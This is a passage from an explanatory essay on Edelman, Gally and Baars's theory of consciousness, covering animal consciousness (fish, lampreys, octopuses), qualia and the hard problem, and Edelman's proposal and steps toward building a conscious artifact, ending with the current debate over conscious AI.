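Anatomy also doesn't settle whether mammals and birds inherited their shared abilities or evolved them separately. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe a proposal by Zacks and colleagues, based on comparisons of jawed fish, that early vertebrates had a workspace in the forerunner of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. On this proposal, other regions took over the broadcasting later, as mammals and birds evolved. If so, both could have inherited a workspace from a common ancestor even though its present locations evolved separately. Fish could have inherited it too, which would be a reason to think they are conscious.

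### Fish and lampreys

Feinberg and Mallatt argue more broadly that fish are conscious. Their concept of consciousness is close to Edelman's primary consciousness, but they think it arose with the first vertebrates, more than 520 million years ago.

Feinberg and Mallatt's argument depends on maps in the brain. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the brain, and a series of processing stations preserves this layout while adding complexity. Touch and other senses have their own maps. They propose that an animal has conscious images when the upper stations of such a hierarchy combine several senses, with help from the reticular formation, a brainstem network that contributes to attention. In fish and amphibians this happens mainly in the optic tectum, a midbrain structure with maps for sight, touch, hearing, balance and pain. The centre of consciousness then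 shifted gradually to the forebrain in reptiles, birds and mammals.

All living vertebrates have the maps, so Feinberg and Mallatt infer that the common ancestor of vertebrates had them too. They think the lamprey, a jawless fish, is probably the simplest living vertebrate with experiences. They exclude simpler animals, such as sea slugs, that can learn but lack these hierarchies, and note that computers can learn without being conscious.

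The anatomy is much better established than the conclusion drawn from it. Feinberg and Mallatt assume that certain complex maps go with conscious scenes, and finding those maps in lampreys cannot confirm the assumption. Mammals also have a tectum, but in Feinberg and Mallatt's scheme, conscious images in mammals emerge only with a contribution from the cortex. The scheme therefore needs an explanation of why a tectum is enough in a fish but not in a mouse. A tectum may be enough only if the senses finally come together there, but this is a further hypothesis.

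Edelman would probably have resisted it, because he doubted that babies with a midbrain but very little cortex were conscious. Whether they are is still disputed. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* (2020) says that most researchers who study humans think the upper brainstem only enables consciousness, but that the evidence does not rule out the minority view that it can produce experience. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (2025) defends a related view, in which basic arousal, including pain, is a form of consciousness that needs no cortex and may have evolved early in the vertebrates. If that is right, the thalamocortical account describes how mammals came to have rich conscious scenes, but does not explain why animals feel anything at all.

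### Octopuses and the two declarations

Octopuses are a harder test because their brains evolved separately from those of vertebrates. In 2013, Edelman and Gally wrote that researchers had "rarely, if ever" characterised reentry in an invertebrate, and that it might have evolved fairly recently. *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes* (2015) presents cephalopods, which include octopuses and squid, as a problem for Edelman because they learn and appear to be aware. Octopuses may have reentry that nobody has yet described, be conscious without it, or behave intelligently without being conscious. Only the second possibility would refute Edelman's theory, and behaviour alone cannot show which is true.

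David Edelman, a different neuroscientist from Gerald Edelman, has studied octopuses. White reports that a paper he wrote with Baars and Anil Seth found no sign in octopuses of the capacity for narrative that language gives people. On Gerald Edelman's definitions, this would count against octopuses having higher-order consciousness but leave open whether they have primary consciousness.

David Edelman also helped to edit *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (Low, 2012), which went well beyond what Gerald Edelman and Gally wrote in 2013. The declaration stated that all mammals and birds, and "many other creatures, including octopuses", have the neurological substrates that generate consciousness. It added that an animal without a neocortex could apparently still have emotional experiences.

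More than 500 academics and scientists signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in 2024. According to doc.surf's *Animal consciousness*, the declaration finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in other vertebrates and many invertebrates. It covers more animals than the 2012 Cambridge text but makes weaker claims about most of them. The Cambridge text put octopuses in the same class as mammals and birds, whereas the New York declaration makes its strongest claim only about mammals and birds. This more cautious position fits the evidence better, because the Cambridge claim that octopuses have the substrates of consciousness presupposes that scientists know what those substrates are, and the disputes over crows and lampreys suggest that they do not.

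## How does the paper treat subjective experience, and why propose a conscious artifact?

Edelman, Gally and Baars hold that no scientific description can give its reader the experience it describes. According to Conscious Entities' *A unified theory of consciousness* (2011), they reason that neural and bodily responses are private by nature. Reading a full account of how chilli affects the nerves of the tongue will not make the reader's mouth burn, because the reader's own nerves are not responding to chilli.

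Philosophers use the word "qualia" for felt qualities such as this burning. In the 2003 paper that Closer to Truth quotes, Edelman identified qualia with the discriminations that the Dynamic Core makes possible. On this view, the burn of chilli is one of a vast number of states the core could have entered, and it differs from warmth, sourness and the others. Each quale has its own underlying anatomy and activity, so researchers can study how differences in experience correlate with differences in the brain, even though they can't share the experience.

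Privacy explains why a neuroscientist cannot feel a patient's pain, but not why the patient feels it.

### The self and meaning

Edelman and his co-authors acknowledge that their joint mechanism does not by itself account for subjective experience, the sense of self, or intentionality (the way thoughts are about things). They sketch answers to the last two based on the "behavioural trinity" of brain, body and world. The Dynamic Core combines signals from the senses and muscles with stored memories, and they suggest that this can generate concepts. A concept of a cup, for example, might draw on the sight of cups, the movements of grasping them, and memories of drinking. The reviewer at Conscious Entities thinks this may be on the right track, but that it only indicates the kind of theory needed. It does not explain what makes a pattern of brain activity be about cups.

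Edelman, Gally and Baars attribute the sense of self to the brain's responses to signals from its own body, including proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. One reader of the review objected that Jean-Dominique Bauby had a very strong sense of self, though he was almost completely paralysed when he dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*. His case suggests that an adult can keep a sense of self without much current movement, but it does not decisively refute their account, because such paralysis often leaves much bodily sensation intact and Bauby had decades of memories of moving.

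### Does experience cause anything?

"Biology of Consciousness" claims that "consciousness itself is not causal". In a passage that a commenter quotes below the Conscious Entities review, Edelman and his co-authors write that the underlying neural structures are causal, and that a conscious individual responds to a "causal illusion". On this view, when a thirsty person reaches for water, the neural activity underlying the thirst moves the arm, and the feeling of thirst accompanies that activity without causing the movement.

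This sounds like epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events produce experience but experience causes nothing. The reviewer offers two ways to read it. Experience might be like billows on the sea, which people can talk about but which have no theory apart from the physics of moving water. Or it might be like a table's being a genuine Hepplewhite, the work of a famous eighteenth-century furniture maker. This doesn't help the table hold up cups, but it may be why someone paid a high price for it. The reviewer thinks Edelman, Gally and Baars lean towards the first reading, and doubts that it leaves enough room for people's sense that they act for reasons.

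The billows reading isn't really epiphenomenalism. A billow can capsize a boat because it is moving water. If experience were neural activity in the same sense, it would have all the effects of that activity, and it would be misleading to say that it causes nothing. The Hepplewhite reading also gives experience some role in explaining what people do. Taken literally, the quoted passage is therefore more epiphenomenalist than either reading, although its authors may only have meant that experience adds no force beyond that of the neurons.

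Taken literally, the claim that qualia have no effects has the awkward consequence that qualia don't cause people to talk about them. Someone would say "my tooth hurts" because of the neural activity that underlies the pain, and the hurting itself would contribute nothing.

It also seems to conflict with what Edelman told Kruglinski in 2009, that the evolutionary advantage of consciousness is "quite clear" because it gives an animal the capacity to plan. The two statements are compatible if the advantage belongs to the neural activity. A heart makes a sound when it pumps, but evolution favoured hearts for the pumping. It could likewise have favoured brains for integrating many signals, with experience as an unavoidable accompaniment. "Biology of Consciousness" takes roughly this view when it describes the causal illusion as an outcome of selection for animals that can make plans. But then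 the evolutionary explanation applies to the circuits that help an animal escape a tiger, and not to the animal's experience of the tiger.

Baars now makes the point differently in *Consciousness Has an Integrative Function* (2026). He opposes the idea that consciousness is only a side effect of the brain, because genetic pressures shape adaptations and those pressures are causal. This argument is strong if experience and the neural process are the same thing, but if they are distinct, it shows only that the process is an adaptation.

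### Edelman's reply to the hard problem

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "hard problem" for the question of why physical processes come with experience at all. Explaining how the brain discriminates, remembers or reports is "easy" by comparison, because it only requires finding a mechanism that performs the function. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers argues that explaining any such function leaves open why performing it is associated with experience.

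Edelman replied in 2003 that the hard problem is "ill posed". He thought it rested on the expectation that a theory could make an observer experience a quality just by describing it. No theory can do that, and he did not find this embarrassing. He compared the situation to physics, which makes progress even though it has not explained why there is something rather than nothing. He expected consciousness to lose its mystery once scientists understood the mechanisms in more detail.

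The first part of this reply misses Chalmers's question. Someone can accept that no description of pain will hurt and still ask why anything hurts. The comparison with physics is a better answer, because on that view something may remain unexplained, but this shouldn't stop the research. According to the commentary in Closer to Truth, the comparison holds only loosely, because why there is something rather than nothing is partly a question about the past, whereas experience is happening now and can be studied. The commentary also points out that the work Edelman wanted to pursue consists of the easy problems.

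Identifying qualia with discriminations also doesn't explain why any discrimination is felt. One of the robots built at Edelman's institute could tell striped blocks from blotchy ones, but nobody supposed that it felt anything when it did so. Edelman could answer that only the hugely varied, integrated discriminations of a Dynamic Core are felt. That may be true, but he would still need to explain why those discriminations are felt and others aren't.

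In 2011 Edelman, Gally and Baars redefined the hard problem of consciousness. They wrote that the "truly hard problem" is to give a mechanistic account of how the brain entails consciousness, from molecules up to whole systems. One reader of the paper found this almost comical, because how the brain entails consciousness was already the hard problem. The redefinition still suggests why they wanted to build a conscious artifact. A mechanistic account requires control over the mechanism, which researchers do not have in a living brain.

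### The proposal to build one

In a passage White quotes, Edelman and his co-authors argue that researchers have to accept that they cannot trace the causal chains at every level of complexity in the brain circuits that contribute to consciousness. They therefore propose building a conscious artifact. A brain-based device, a robot controlled by a simulated nervous system, "would be key to success" because its builders could record everything in it. Edelman told Kruglinski that his team could already trace all the simulated connections behind anything such a device did, and could check every 200 milliseconds what had been firing.

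Edelman and his co-authors thought the device might need far fewer simulated neurons and synapses than a whole human brain to have a particular mental property, such as imagery. The reviewer at Conscious Entities describes the benchmark for success as clear signs that the machine can rotate an image or hold a simulation in mind. Psychologists can measure mental rotation by timing people as they judge whether two pictures show the same object at different angles. People take longer when the difference in angle is greater, as if they were turning one picture in their heads.

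This test requires no language, so it suits a paper about primary consciousness. The test's weakness is that a machine might rotate an internal image without experiencing it.

### The ten steps of 2006

Edelman had been thinking about such a machine for some years. In *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, Krichmar (2021) recounts a 2006 meeting at the Neurosciences Institute, where he was a research fellow. After Krichmar reported on a conference about machine consciousness, Edelman said it was time to build a conscious artifact and listed ten steps without notes.

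| Step | What it involved, as Krichmar recalls or interprets it |
|---|---|
| 1. Reentrant architecture | Groups of neurons with two-way connections |
| 2. Thalamocortical system | A detailed simulation of the thalamus and cortex, to support a Dynamic Core |
| 3. Value systems | Signals such as hunger, fear and reward that shape learning |
| 4. Phenotype | A body with flexible parts and a sense of its own position |
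| 5. Motor control | Copies of movement commands, to compare expected with actual results |
| 6. Generalization in learning and memory | Using what it learned in one task in another |
| 7. Communication | Reporting its state and intentions to another device |
| 8. Thought | Probably mental simulation and imagination |
| 9. Language | Reports that show a self and higher-order consciousness |
| 10. Kindergarten | A course of teaching, because builders could not load all this in at the start |

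Edelman listed the steps roughly in the order one would build the machine. He thought that choosing and ordering actions was a first step towards the syntax of language, which is partly why motor control comes before communication. He also said that the machine could use any sensors, as long as they included touch.

Krichmar warns that the account relies on one page of notes and on memories about 15 years old, and recalls that until this meeting Edelman had thought a conscious machine either impossible or not worth building. Edelman is unlikely to have thought it impossible, because in *Conscious artifacts*, an interview recorded in July 2005, he had already said that "it will happen" and compared the excitement of meeting such a machine to that of finding intelligence in outer space.

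The list requires much more than the 2011 benchmark does. A machine could rotate images without steps 7, 9 or 10, and the last few steps are aimed at higher-order consciousness.

### What Edelman's institute built

The institute's brain-based devices had made some progress on the first four steps. Edelman (2007) describes Darwin VII, which moved among blocks painted with stripes or blobs. It had simulated systems for vision, hearing, movement and value, and it "tasted" a block by gripping it and measuring how well it conducted electricity. The value system responded to good and bad tastes, and Darwin VII learned to avoid the bad-tasting blocks by sight.

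Another device controlled a Segway that played football against a team from Carnegie Mellon University, whose Segway ran a conventional AI program. Edelman told Kruglinski that his team won all five games. He attributed this to learning, since programmers cannot write rules for every situation in a game. The contrast was fair at the time, but learning no longer distinguishes brain-based devices from the rest of AI, because most AI systems now learn too.

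These devices were tiny compared with a brain. In 2009, the most complex had fewer than a million neurons and up to about 10 million synapses, whereas Edelman put the human cortex at 30 billion neurons and a million billion connections. The devices also became inactive whenever they received no input.

Eugene Izhikevich and Edelman then made a much larger model, with a million simulated neurons and almost half a billion synapses connected according to the anatomy of a cat's brain. It stayed active without input and produced rhythms like those of a real cortex, which nobody had programmed in. Edelman was delighted, and said that the brain was "already speaking to itself", which he considered necessary for a conscious artifact. But ongoing activity is far from sufficient, since brains are also active in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia.

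The institute came closest to the 2011 benchmark with a humanoid robot. In *Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience*, McKinstry, Fleischer and colleagues (2016) proposed that mental rotation is a learned sequence. Their robot watched an object turn, and its simulated nervous system learned the order of the resulting activity patterns. The robot could then regenerate a similar sequence internally after a brief look at the stationary object. It used this sequence to judge whether two views at different angles showed the same object, and like people, it took longer when the angle between them was larger.

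This is a success for the idea that a small simulated network can produce a particular mental ability, but it is much less clear whether it is a step towards consciousness. McKinstry and colleagues define imagery as a perception-like representation that occurs when the stimulus is absent. A replayed sequence of activity meets that definition, whether or not anyone experiences it. If few people would call the robot conscious even though it passed the test, the test is too weak to show consciousness.

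Krichmar concluded in 2021 that none of the ten steps had been adequately addressed and that no one had combined them all in one system. Nobody appears to have done so since. Later projects have taken up parts of the programme. For example, *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent* (2024) puts an artificial agent with a workspace into a realistic environment with several kinds of sensory input. It develops Baars's half of the joint account but does not simulate a thalamus and cortex.

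### How would anyone know, and what would people owe it?

Edelman wanted a stricter test than image rotation. He told Kruglinski that the artifact might have to report its experiences through some kind of language. Scientists would test it without telling it what they were testing, and keep changing the test. If its reports matched every change, the scientists could be fairly confident that it was conscious.

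A dog, which Edelman considered conscious, would fail this test, so failing would not show that a machine lacked experience. Passing is also weaker evidence than it seemed in 2009, because language models can now answer unfamiliar questions about what they supposedly perceive and feel, having learned from an enormous amount of human writing about perceiving and feeling. And if the claim that consciousness causes nothing is true, experience never affects what a machine reports, so a test can at best show that the machine has the kind of mechanism that the theory associates with experience.

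Edelman did not want the conscious artifact to be a copy of a mouse or any other species, because it would not be alive. He defined living as copying DNA and replicating under natural selection. He said in 2005 that an artifact with a different body would have a different kind of consciousness, and that it might divide up the world in an entirely different way. He found this exciting rather than frightening.

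He hoped that people would treat a conscious artifact as having the value of a living thing, and said he would "feel bad about unplugging it", though he called this a personal response. To the worry that conscious machines would add to the suffering in the world, he replied that the artifact's body and brain would be quite different from a human's. This was less convincing, because a dog's body and brain are also different from a human's, and dogs can suffer. His design also called for value systems that signal fear and produce aversive responses, so if the machine were conscious, some of its experiences might well be unpleasant.

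### The debate about conscious AI

Many researchers now ask whether AI systems could be conscious without being modelled on brains. *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* (2020) quotes Dehaene and colleagues' view that consciousness arises from particular kinds of information processing, which the brain's hardware happens to carry out. They argue that a machine that processed information in these ways would behave as though it were conscious. It would know that it was seeing something, express confidence in it, and report it to others.

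Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned this approach into a checklist in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and developed the method further in 2025. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, and derive "indicators" from several scientific theories. Four come from workspace theory: specialised parts that work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity, a broadcast from the workspace to all the parts, and a form of attention that lets the system query the parts in turn. In 2023 they judged that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators.

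One objection is that a workspace defined only by its function is too easy to find. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* (2023) points out that the bloodstream also collects signals from many sources and makes them available throughout the body. A list of several indicators handles this case better than a single indicator, because the bloodstream cannot use attention to query the organs in turn. Still, the objection shows why it matters that Edelman specified the machinery as well as the function.

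Edelman's requirements would exclude ordinary language models. A typical model produces each word by passing signals through its layers in one direction, then adds that word to its next input. This loop lacks the continuous exchange between many areas that Edelman called reentry. Such a model also has no body to regulate. Training with rewards somewhat resembles a value system, but Edelman's value systems kept shaping a device's learning as it acted in the world.

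Anil Seth, who joined the Neurosciences Institute in 2001 and regards Edelman as a mentor, shares Edelman's conviction that brains do not work with "logic and a clock". In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he goes further than Edelman did and argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. A program can be separated from the computer that runs it, but what brain cells do is inseparable from how they keep themselves going, and Seth thinks that experience is rooted in the brain's regulation of a living body. If so, a simulated brain would not be conscious.

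"Biology of Consciousness" falls between these positions. Its workspace consists of reentrant circuits in a thalamocortical system that belongs to a body, so the paper doesn't support the idea that a workspace in software is enough. But it also conflicts with Seth's view, because Edelman, Gally and Baars expected a device with a simulated brain to be a candidate for consciousness. They called their account strictly biological, yet their proposal makes sense only if consciousness depends on the organisation of cell activity rather than on living cells themselves. That is closer to Butlin and Long's working hypothesis than Edelman's hostility to computer metaphors would suggest. According to a 2014 post at Conscious Entities, he expected a conscious machine to run a selective system of some kind. He objected to describing brains as programs that follow instructions, but that objection doesn't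 exclude computers, which can simulate selection.
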